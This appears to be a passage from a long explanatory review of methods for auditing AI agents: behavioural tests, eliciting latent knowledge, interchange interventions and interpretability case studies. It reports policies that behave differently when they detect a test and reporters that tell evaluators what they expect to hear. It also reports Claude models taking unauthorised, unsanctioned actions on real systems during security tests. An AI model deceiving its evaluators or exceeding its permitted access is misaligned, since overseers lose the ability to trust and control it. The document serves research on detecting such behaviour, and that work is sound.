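A policy's behaviour may depend on whether it detects that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that behavioural tests can't distinguish two policies that act alike when they detect a test but differently when they don't. The proof assumes that training could produce such policies, so it doesn't show that they are likely.

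### Does the agent consider its decisions harmful or unfair?

Bellot and colleagues also ask what an agent's behaviour reveals about its view of harm and fairness. Under their definitions, a decision harms someone who would have been better off under a default decision. A decision is fair to someone if its expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened, so they belong to the imagining layer.

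Even perfect experiments leave open some questions about what would have happened to the same individual under a different treatment. If half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it, the treatment may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. A clinical trial would give the same result in both cases. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that any assumption strong enough to answer all such questions from experimental data cannot be verified statistically, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment.

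An agent's behaviour reveals almost nothing about whether it considers its decisions fair. If a decision gives members of a group an average utility of u, the agent may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed this by anything from −u to 1 − u. This range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the agent considers its decision unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, so the observer can never conclude that the agent considers the decision even close to fair.

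The agent's view of harm is easier to pin down. Let E₁ be the average utility of the decision and E₀ that of the default, where each outcome counts as 0 or 1. The share of people harmed must then satisfy

max(0, E₀ − E₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(E₀, 1 − E₁).

In the medical example, the training recovery rates of 0.6 and 0.4 imply that a grounded agent believes treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of patients compared with treatment 0. The formula printed in the paper gives the same range here, but it can't be right in general. If a treatment and the default both always worked, the formula would imply that the treatment harms everyone.

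### Training the agent to say what it believes

If an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal what it believes, an auditor might ask it. Language models often leave out the real reasons for their choices, so developers would first have to train the agent to answer honestly. Friedl and colleagues study whether this is possible for questions about facts the developers can't observe, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

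Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's own model. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee overrules his linesmen's correct call because he wrongly believes they take bribes. But they prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a reasonable way to train for honesty.

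The difficulty is that the reward depends on an evaluator's verdict. Suppose the sprinkler controller must also report each evening whether the lawn is wet. It can work this out from the dawn humidity and the setting it chose, but the evaluator who grades the report sees only the sensor. An honest reporter says what it believes about the lawn, while an evaluation simulator says what it expects the evaluator to believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) traces this distinction to a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, who called the two policies the direct translator and the human simulator.

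If no bursts occur in training, the sensor always matches the lawn and the evaluator is always right. The honest reporter and the simulator then give the same answers and earn the same reward. After a burst in deployment, the honest reporter says the lawn is dry and the simulator says it is wet. This is a case of goal-environment ambiguity. In their impossibility theorem, Friedl and colleagues apply their general result about such ambiguity to any evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. They conclude that training may produce the simulator. Feedback that depends only on behaviour therefore can't guarantee an honest agent, even if all of it is correct.

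Including bursts in training makes the problem worse if the evaluator still sees only the sensor. After each burst, the evaluator marks "wet" as correct, so the honest reporter loses reward and the simulator doesn't. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect. Developers who want to train on harder questions therefore need an evaluator who can answer them correctly, or at least one whose errors follow no pattern.

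### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Neither the general result nor the theorem covers a training method that reliably favours honest reporters. But developers couldn't confirm from the agent's answers that they had such a method, because both policies behave identically during training.

Better instruments can also help. With a moisture probe in the soil, the evaluator could grade reports correctly after a burst. Each improvement removes some of the cases in which the two policies differ, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every relevant fact.

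*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it in deployment to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. But all the feedback comes from real evaluators, so a model that learned to imagine a somewhat better but still fallible evaluator could fit that feedback as well as one that learned to imagine an ideal evaluator.

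The theorem also doesn't cover feedback based on a network's internals. Two controllers that give the same answers may compute them differently, and Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback through interpretability methods, which examine those computations. Some evidence suggests that a network's internals contain the relevant information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites a 2022 study by Burns and colleagues, who found, without using labels, patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true.

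Methods that do use labels can have the same ambiguity. If the labels come from the garden's sensor, a classifier trained on the controller's internal activity may detect what the network represents about the sensor instead of the lawn. In a simulator, where the auditor knows the state of both, the auditor could use a burst on a dry morning to tell which of the two the classifier had found.

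## How can a causal model be tested against a network's internals?

An auditor who has a network's weights can record the activity of its units on any input and overwrite that activity while the network runs. The auditor can therefore test directly whether a controller uses an internal estimate, such as an estimate that July is dry.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading a network's activity. The analyst runs the network on many labelled inputs, records the activity h at one layer and fits a weighted sum, w·h + b, whose sign predicts the label. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activity contains information about the label, but a causal claim requires showing that the network uses that information, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*.

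A small constructed agent illustrates the difference. Like agent A in the T-maze, it turns left on grass and right on sand, wherever the pill is. Its hidden layer has two neurons:

- The pill neuron, p, is −1 if the pill is on the left and +1 if it is on the right.
- The floor neuron, f, is −1 on grass and +1 on sand.

The agent turns right if f is above zero and left otherwise. A probe can read the pill's side perfectly from the pill neuron, but the turn doesn't depend on that neuron. An auditor who trusted the probe might wrongly conclude that the agent follows the pill. If the pill was always on the left in grass mazes and on the right in sand mazes when the probe was trained, the probe might even read the pill's side from the floor neuron.

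### Swapping activity between two inputs

To find out whether the network uses the information, the analyst has to change it. A causal abstraction is a tested correspondence between a simple causal model and a network's internal computation. Intervening on a variable in the simple model should have the same effect on the output as intervening on the matching part of the network. The usual test works as follows:

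1. Write a high-level causal model of how the network might do the task, with at least one variable between input and output.
2. Choose a site where the network might store that variable, such as a neuron or a direction in a layer's activity.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record the activity at the site.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the activity at the site with the recorded activity. This is an interchange intervention.
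5. Run the high-level model on the base, with the variable set to its value on the source, and note the output.
6. Repeat this for many pairs and count how often the two outputs agree.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (pairs on which the network and the high-level model agree after the swap) / (all pairs).

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, gives an example from addition. The high-level model has a variable for whether to carry a one. The base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. With the source's carry, the high-level model outputs 32 instead of 42. If the network also outputs 32 after the swap, that is evidence that the site stores the carry. Ordinary test questions couldn't provide this evidence, because a network that had memorised every sum would give the same answers as one that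 carries.

### Two rival models of the maze agent

Suppose an auditor has two high-level models of the constructed maze agent, "pill side decides" and "floor type decides". In each model, a single variable determines the turn, so after a swap the model predicts the turn that matches that variable's value in the source maze.

| Source maze | "Pill side decides" predicts | "Floor type decides" predicts |
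|---|---|---|
| Grass, pill on the left | Left | Left |
| Sand, pill on the right | Right | Right |
| Grass, pill on the right | Right | Left |
| Sand, pill on the left | Left | Right |

The models disagree only if the source is one of the two mismatched mazes. The next table gives the IIA for each combination of site and model. The matched column uses the four pairs made from the two matched mazes, and the mismatched column uses the eight pairs with a mismatched source and any base.

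| Site swapped | Model tested | IIA, matched pairs | IIA, mismatched sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill neuron | Pill side decides | 50% | 50% |
| Pill neuron | Floor type decides | 50% | 50% |
| Floor neuron | Pill side decides | 100% | 0% |
| Floor neuron | Floor type decides | 100% | 100% |

Matched pairs show that the floor neuron controls the turn, but they don't show what the neuron represents, because the floor and the pill change together. Swapping the pill neuron has no effect, but it still scores 50% because the agent's unchanged turn matches the prediction half the time.

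Mueller and colleagues choose their pairs on the same principle. A network answering multiple-choice questions might store the right answer's position or its letter, so they change both between base and source. If the patched site stores the position, the network should give the letter that the base question has at the source answer's position. If it stores the letter, the network should give the source answer's letter.

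But their procedure also discards every example in which the network gets the base or the source wrong. The maze agent reaches the pill only in matched mazes, so this filter would remove exactly the pairs that distinguish the two models, and an audit of the agent would fail. The filter makes sense for studying how a network solves a task, but an auditor looking for a shortcut needs the examples the network gets wrong.

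Running an agent this simple in mismatched mazes would be enough to show that it follows the floor, but the swap also shows where the network stores the floor type.

### Learning which direction to swap

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose the maze agent's two neurons instead hold the mixtures n₁ = p + f and n₂ = p − f, and it turns right if n₁ is greater than n₂. It behaves exactly as before, but neither neuron stores the floor type by itself. The analyst can still swap the activity along one direction, given by a vector d of length 1:

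h_new = h_base + d [d · (h_source − h_base)].

The floor type is encoded along d = (1, −1)/√2. The base is grass with the pill on the left, which has activity (−2, 0), and the source is sand with the pill on the right, which has activity (2, 0). The swap produces (0, −2), the agent's activity for sand with the pill on the left, so it has transferred the source's floor type and kept the base's pill position.

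Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes how training freezes the network's weights and adjusts only the subspace, which is defined by one or more perpendicular directions. Each training example has a base, a source and the output the high-level model predicts. Gradient descent changes the directions to make that output more likely after the swap. The analyst then measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

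The result also depends on the choice of pairs. With only matched mazes, every direction within a 90-degree range scores 100%. That range includes the first neuron's direction, which mixes the pill and the floor equally. Adding mismatched mazes and testing "floor type decides" narrows the range to 45 degrees, centred on the true floor direction.

### Which methods locate variables best?

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that select from a ready-made set of components. These can be single neurons, principal components (the directions in which activity varies most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activity by combining a few of many features. The table shows some of their results for the language model Llama-3.1 8B, measured as percent IIA averaged over layers.

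| What the method swaps | Position of the correct answer | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 | 38 | 64 |
| Selected principal components | 53 | 37 | 62 |
| All activity at the site | 46 | 35 | 53 |

DAS did best on most tasks, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the high-level model. Autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons. No method located the carry variable well, and in a second model, Gemma-2 2B, the results for it were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a way that linear methods can't isolate.

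DAS needs an algorithm for the whole task and a curated list of input pairs. Muratore and Mathis replace both with a short "semantic program", which lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them. For the position of the correct answer, the program lists the question's four letters in order and states that the base question should take on the source question's position. The training target comes from the frozen network's output on the source question. If the network gives the second option 82% of the probability there, the swap should make it give the second option 82% on the base question.

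With the same amount of data and training, this method performed about as well as DAS on *MIB*, though it did worse on the questions about cities. Its main advantage for an audit is that it needs no correct answers, so it can learn from inputs that the network gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested this on school science questions, using a training set on which Gemma-2 2B answered 79.7% correctly. In the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, it reproduced its own wrong choice after the swap in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. In the maze, labels based on the correct turn would likewise point to the pill, while the agent's own turns would point to the floor.

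The programs were easy to write because each task had few possible answers. But for the carry, even listing the possible answers requires solving the sum.

### With no limit on the map, any algorithm fits

DAS assumes that a network stores each variable along straight directions. Some variables may have a more complicated form. Letting the search use nonlinear functions of the activity could find these variables, but it can also make the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if nothing limits the map between activity and variables, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task.

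The proof's most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activity at every layer, and that some activity at each layer would produce each possible output. The map can then work like a lookup table, carrying out the computation that the analyst attributes to the network. It identifies both inputs from their activity, finds the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and writes in activity that produces that answer.

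In experiments, gradient descent found such maps even for networks that can't do the task. In one task, a network receives four short lists of numbers and must decide whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. In a small trained network, linear maps located these two comparisons in the early layers and did much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so they didn't show where the comparisons were located. They also scored above 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

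In the other main experiment, language models read a sentence about two people and had to name the one who receives something. The high-level model's only inner variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size tested. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

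One reply is to allow only linear maps. Their scores followed the largest model's real performance much more closely, though even they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this restriction intuitively persuasive but can't justify it formally. Researchers had a similar debate about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

Testing on new inputs is a stronger safeguard if they differ enough from the training inputs. The nonlinear maps worked on ordinary held-out sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Analysts can also repeat the whole search on an untrained network, or on a control task with arbitrary labels. If the score is just as high there, the original score is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

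### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can also create a connection that the network itself lacks. This requires one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. In the first version of the maze agent, a linear map could double the change in the pill neuron and add it to the floor neuron. If the base were a grass maze with the pill on the left, a source with the pill on the right would then raise the floor neuron from −1 to 3, and the agent would turn right. If all the bases are matched mazes, the hypothesis "pill side decides" scores 100%, although the pill neuron has no effect on the turn.

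Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and found examples in real language models. In one, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. In Llama-3.1 8B, a map only slightly more flexible than the one in standard DAS seemed to find the carry that the methods in *MIB* had failed to locate. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on them, but not proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

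Another check is to swap all the activity at the site. This involves no learning, so it shows what the network itself passes on. In the maze example, the agent still turns left after a swap of all the activity from grass with the pill on the right, which exposes the parasite. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with the full swap in six small language models. DAS moved the output significantly further at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

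Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how swapping one part of a network's activations can have more effect than swapping all of them. The effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the full swap, so one part can have a larger effect than the full swap if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the mixed version of the maze agent, a full swap from matched grass to matched sand raises n₁ − n₂ by 4. A swap along the direction halfway between the first neuron and the floor direction raises it by 4.83, and a swap along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.83. Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it favours directions whose effect exceeds that of the full swap. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared.

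This check is useful when the high-level model predicts the source's own answer. It is less useful for a variable such as answer position, because a full swap would also transfer the answer's letter.

### Pathways that ordinary inputs never activate

In real mazes, the first agent's floor neuron is always −1 or 1, so the value of 3 in the parasite example lies outside its natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activity outside its natural distribution. Such shifts can be harmless, but they can also activate hidden pathways that produce the predicted output in a way the network never does on real inputs.

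Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily DAS produces successful swaps through dormant pathways by planting such pathways in four language models. Each pathway activated only above a threshold that the test sentences never reached, so it did not change the models' ordinary answers. After a successful swap, the researchers could switch the pathways off to see how much of the result depended on them.

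In a task about choosing "he" or "she", researchers trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their natural range. Between 81% and 100% of its successes were false, meaning they came mainly through the planted pathways. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, the share was only 0.2% to 7%. On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far the swapped activity lay from natural activity did worse than chance at identifying the false successes.

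A better test measures activity in the layers after the swap. Liu and Chen forced each later unit back into the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the swap's effect disappeared. This worked well when individual units had left their natural range, but often failed when only the combination of their values was unusual. They also trained DAS on GPT-2 with a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, this reduced the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

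In a check of unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps relied on units outside their natural range. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of false successes that involved out-of-range units, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations of in-range values. Hidden pathways that use such combinations could therefore be common without this check revealing them.

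### What a successful swap presupposes

*General agents contain world models* raises a different concern in a footnote, that a common argument for world models may assume what it is meant to show. Researchers often argue that a network has a world model because editing its representation of the world changes its behaviour as if the world itself had changed. According to the paper, requiring behaviour to change in this way amounts to assuming that the agent acts well under interventions and so, by Richens and Everitt's theorem, that it has a causal model.

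The risk is smaller if the analyst measures the response instead of assuming it, and asks only which variable decides an action. For example, swapping the maze agent's pill neuron could have changed its turn but didn't. Even when swapping one variable does change an action, that is weak evidence that the agent models how its environment works.

A swap also requires two inputs on which the variable differs, so it works well for cues such as the floor but less well for assumptions that never vary. The sensor-wetting controller, for example, may predict on every dry morning that a burst will wet the sensor. No two of its inputs would then differ in that prediction, and there would be nothing to swap. To test this lever from the inside, an auditor would need inputs that show when the burst won't work, such as a camera image of a covered sensor, and a controller that has learned to distinguish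 them from inputs where it will.

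## What has been found inside trained agents?

The two-neuron maze agent is a constructed example, but researchers have made similar edits to agents that learned their own internal representations. A well-known forerunner is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, researchers altered its internal record of the board, and it began to predict moves that were legal in the altered position. In other studies, researchers have edited agents' representations of their goals and plans.

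### The cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the simulated mice that learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They chose this network because they knew it sometimes went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, so they had two candidate goals in mind, the cheese and the corner, before they examined its internals.

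The researchers first ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances in each maze predicted 82.4% of the outcomes correctly, so the choice depended partly on the layout. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between them. Only the number of steps determines how soon the mouse can reach its reward, so the straight-line distance appears to be a cue with no bearing on success.

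About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that works like a map of the maze. The researchers inspected these maps and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze and checked the most likely action at the fork. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the action changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%, which suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something else. The 40% is harder to interpret, because many cheese locations require the same turn at the fork.

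When the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 values to +5.5, in a single channel, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the part of the maze corresponding to that value. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Even at 0.695 per step, the mouse has less than a 3% chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move.

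Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top right corner, so the corner still influenced the mouse.

Mini and colleagues also tried to adjust the two goals separately. They recorded the network's activity on a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the corner drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting that vector had no effect.

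Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector therefore seems to control whether the network detects cheese rather than how strongly the network pursues it. This would explain why adding the vector when the maze already contains cheese changes little.

The experiments show that the cheese's location is a cue, but they don't test what the network predicts will happen when the mouse gets there. They also show that internal evidence can give false reassurance. The 11 channels tracked the intended goal well, yet the network failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of these mazes. An auditor who found those channels but didn't know about the corner might have approved the network.

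### Writing a different plan into a Sokoban agent

The closest evidence of a lever represented inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward, with no built-in model of how boxes move. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board, and runs through all three layers three times before each move.

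Agents of this type solve more levels when they are made to wait a few steps before acting, which suggests that they use the time to plan. Bush and colleagues therefore specified two variables in advance for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable can also take the value "never".

Linear probes decoded both variables from the 32 numbers at a square far better than similar probes did from the board. Across the board, the decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time.

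To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the desired direction to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

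| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors changed the agent's own path surprisingly often. Each average covers five sets of random vectors, and the results vary so much that at least one set in each layer must have succeeded in more than half the levels. Any strong disturbance along the short path may sometimes make the agent avoid it. The best evidence is therefore the result for boxes in the third layer, where the probe vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random ones almost never did.

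Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. This suggests that the agent plans its own path largely by ruling out squares, while how it pushes a box depends more on the direction written at that box.

In a further test, edits that wrote part of the correct plan into the agent's network allowed it to solve levels that it would otherwise have failed. The test used 200 levels with a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. Without the edits, the agent solved none of these levels when it could move immediately, but it solved most of them when it had to wait before moving.

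A disturbance that merely put the agent off a route could explain some of the detours in the earlier test, but is less likely to explain a correct solution. It could still lead to one by delaying the agent and giving it time to plan, so the comparison with random vectors matters here too.

### What the plan is made of

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans of another agent with the same design. Instead of using probes, they inspected all 96 channels in its three layers by hand. In 59 of them, which they called path channels, high activity at a square meant that the agent or a box would later move from that square in a particular direction, or in one of several. They couldn't interpret 21 of the others.

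To check these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the channels that represent the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. These channels have little influence while the agent is pushing a box, which lowers both scores. According to the researchers, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

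The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that pass the next move to the output. This is weak evidence of planning, because changing a signal so close to the output would change the action in almost any network. Making the agent solve a whole level by another route, as Bush and colleagues did, is a harder test.

The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Some weights start short path segments at the boxes and targets. Others extend these segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and removes it. If two routes remain, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers deleted the weights responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

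The analysis also revealed an assumption that the agent's ordinary play would not have shown. The path channels don't represent route length, even though training penalised the agent 0.1 points per step. The agent usually picks the shorter route because segments grow at a limited speed, so a short route tends to connect first. In effect, the policy relies on the first route to connect being the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues used this finding to design a behavioural test that exposed the assumption by making the agent take the longer of two routes. They describe the mismatch with the training reward as benign.

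### Is the box's position a lever?

The edits show that the agent carries out the box movements its network represents, and the weights show that it builds plans backwards from the targets. Some of the weights also encode where a box will end up if the agent pushes it, which is part of a world model. These findings are good evidence that the agent pushes boxes to get them onto targets, which would make a box's position a lever.

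Neither study shows that the agent expects anything to follow from a box reaching a target, because neither changed what a filled target brings about. Bush and colleagues also found that the network still planned routes for boxes in levels with no agent on the board, where no plan could achieve anything. Boxes and targets may therefore be enough to start the planning, whether or not the network expects a reward.

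Editing an agent's plan also differs from editing what it expects its actions to do. Writing "this box will move right" into the network changes what the agent sets out to do. To test what it expects a push to accomplish, researchers could alter the weights it uses to predict where a pushed box will go, then check whether it chooses different pushes. In their closest experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues made these weights 1.4 times stronger. This let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level, so the weights do affect planning, but it didn't change the predicted directions.

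### Why CoinRun's internals gave no warning

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined the network of a CoinRun agent before anyone had reported that such agents run past a coin that isn't at the end of the level. The network outputs an action and a value estimate, which predicts how likely the agent is to finish the level. The researchers used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's activity contributes to an output. They grouped the activity in one layer into a few features and showed which objects raised or lowered the value estimate.

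They started without a particular shortcut in mind, and the display showed errors they hadn't predicted. In one level, the value estimate rose briefly from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the network misidentified the agent itself as a buzzsaw.

To check that the features affected how the agent played, the researchers edited the agent's weights to make it blind to one type of hazard at a time. The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

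| Version of the agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard. Enemies can turn around, which probably explains some of the extra failures with enemies moving right. The edited agent wasn't completely blind to buzzsaws. By comparison, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws when they were made invisible in the game, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them.

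The display also showed that coins raised the value estimate. This doesn't show that the agent was trying to reach the coin, because every training level had its coin at the end, so a visible coin meant that the agent had nearly finished. The coin would predict success equally well for an agent that had only learned to reach the end. The value estimate also isn't the policy, so a network can use the coin to predict success and still ignore it when choosing a move.

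As with the cheese channels, the network therefore represented the intended goal, here the coin, but didn't reliably pursue it. Separating the coin from the end of the level would have required levels with a moved coin, and watching the agent play those levels was enough to expose the failure. Researchers who later looked inside a CoinRun agent already knew about the failure they wanted to explain, and they used levels with moved coins to choose which internal features to study.

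Internal analysis did reveal a different kind of shortcut in an agent that Hilton and colleagues trained on only 100 levels, expecting its features to be harder to interpret. The agent's value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how long the level would take, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. Testing on new levels also exposed the problem, as the two agents trained this way finished nearly every training level but only 62% and 64% of new ones.

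In the same experiment, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of features interpretable in the agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 70% to 96% in those trained on 100,000. This raises a difficulty for auditors, because agents trained in narrow environments are the most likely to have learned to rely on a coincidence and may also be the hardest to interpret. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues still consider the link between varied training and interpretable features highly unproven.

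### Robots and language-model agents

Robot policies show a similar gap between what a network represents and what it does. The robots that Jiang and colleagues tested represented the changed instruction internally, so they failed because it had too little influence on their actions relative to the familiar scene.

Much recent work on language-model agents concerns one cue, whether the model represents its situation as a test. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses how Anthropic studied this cue in Claude Sonnet. Adding a simple vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. As in the maze experiments, the researchers already had the variable in mind and looked for a way to control it.

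Other methods can reveal ideas that nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the original model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

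The researchers checked these cases with independent methods. This mattered because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Like a probe, a description can't show whether the model acts on its belief that it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model that had been deliberately made misaligned, so that there was a known problem to find. AI agents that used the descriptions to investigate this model did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without its training data. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a related tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. The new version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they present the work as preliminary.

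In recent incidents with real consequences, people saw the behaviour before they looked for its causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were safe only if the models' actions couldn't reach real systems. That assumption was false because a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

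Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a batch the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The commands a model ran can't show whether it still took the network for a simulation, since it might run the same commands either way. Its internal activity might help answer that question.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed a similar order. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately enabled internet access in a test of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the institute saw the model take unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic then investigated those nine runs to learn about the model.

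Such investigations are one reason for the change of direction at Anthropic's interpretability team that Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but this has proved difficult. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier.

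Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses such tools to build monitors for its deployed models. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

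## How reliably do these methods catch a policy that exploits spurious structure?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers already suspected a particular shortcut, such as relying on the corner of the maze or the opponent's paddle, but auditors often don't know what to look for. To measure how often a method finds an unknown fault, researchers plant one and see whether someone else can find it. A good test also includes systems without a fault, because otherwise an auditor could pass by flagging every system. Researchers have run such tests on image classifiers, text classifiers and chat models, but on few policies.

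### Image classifiers

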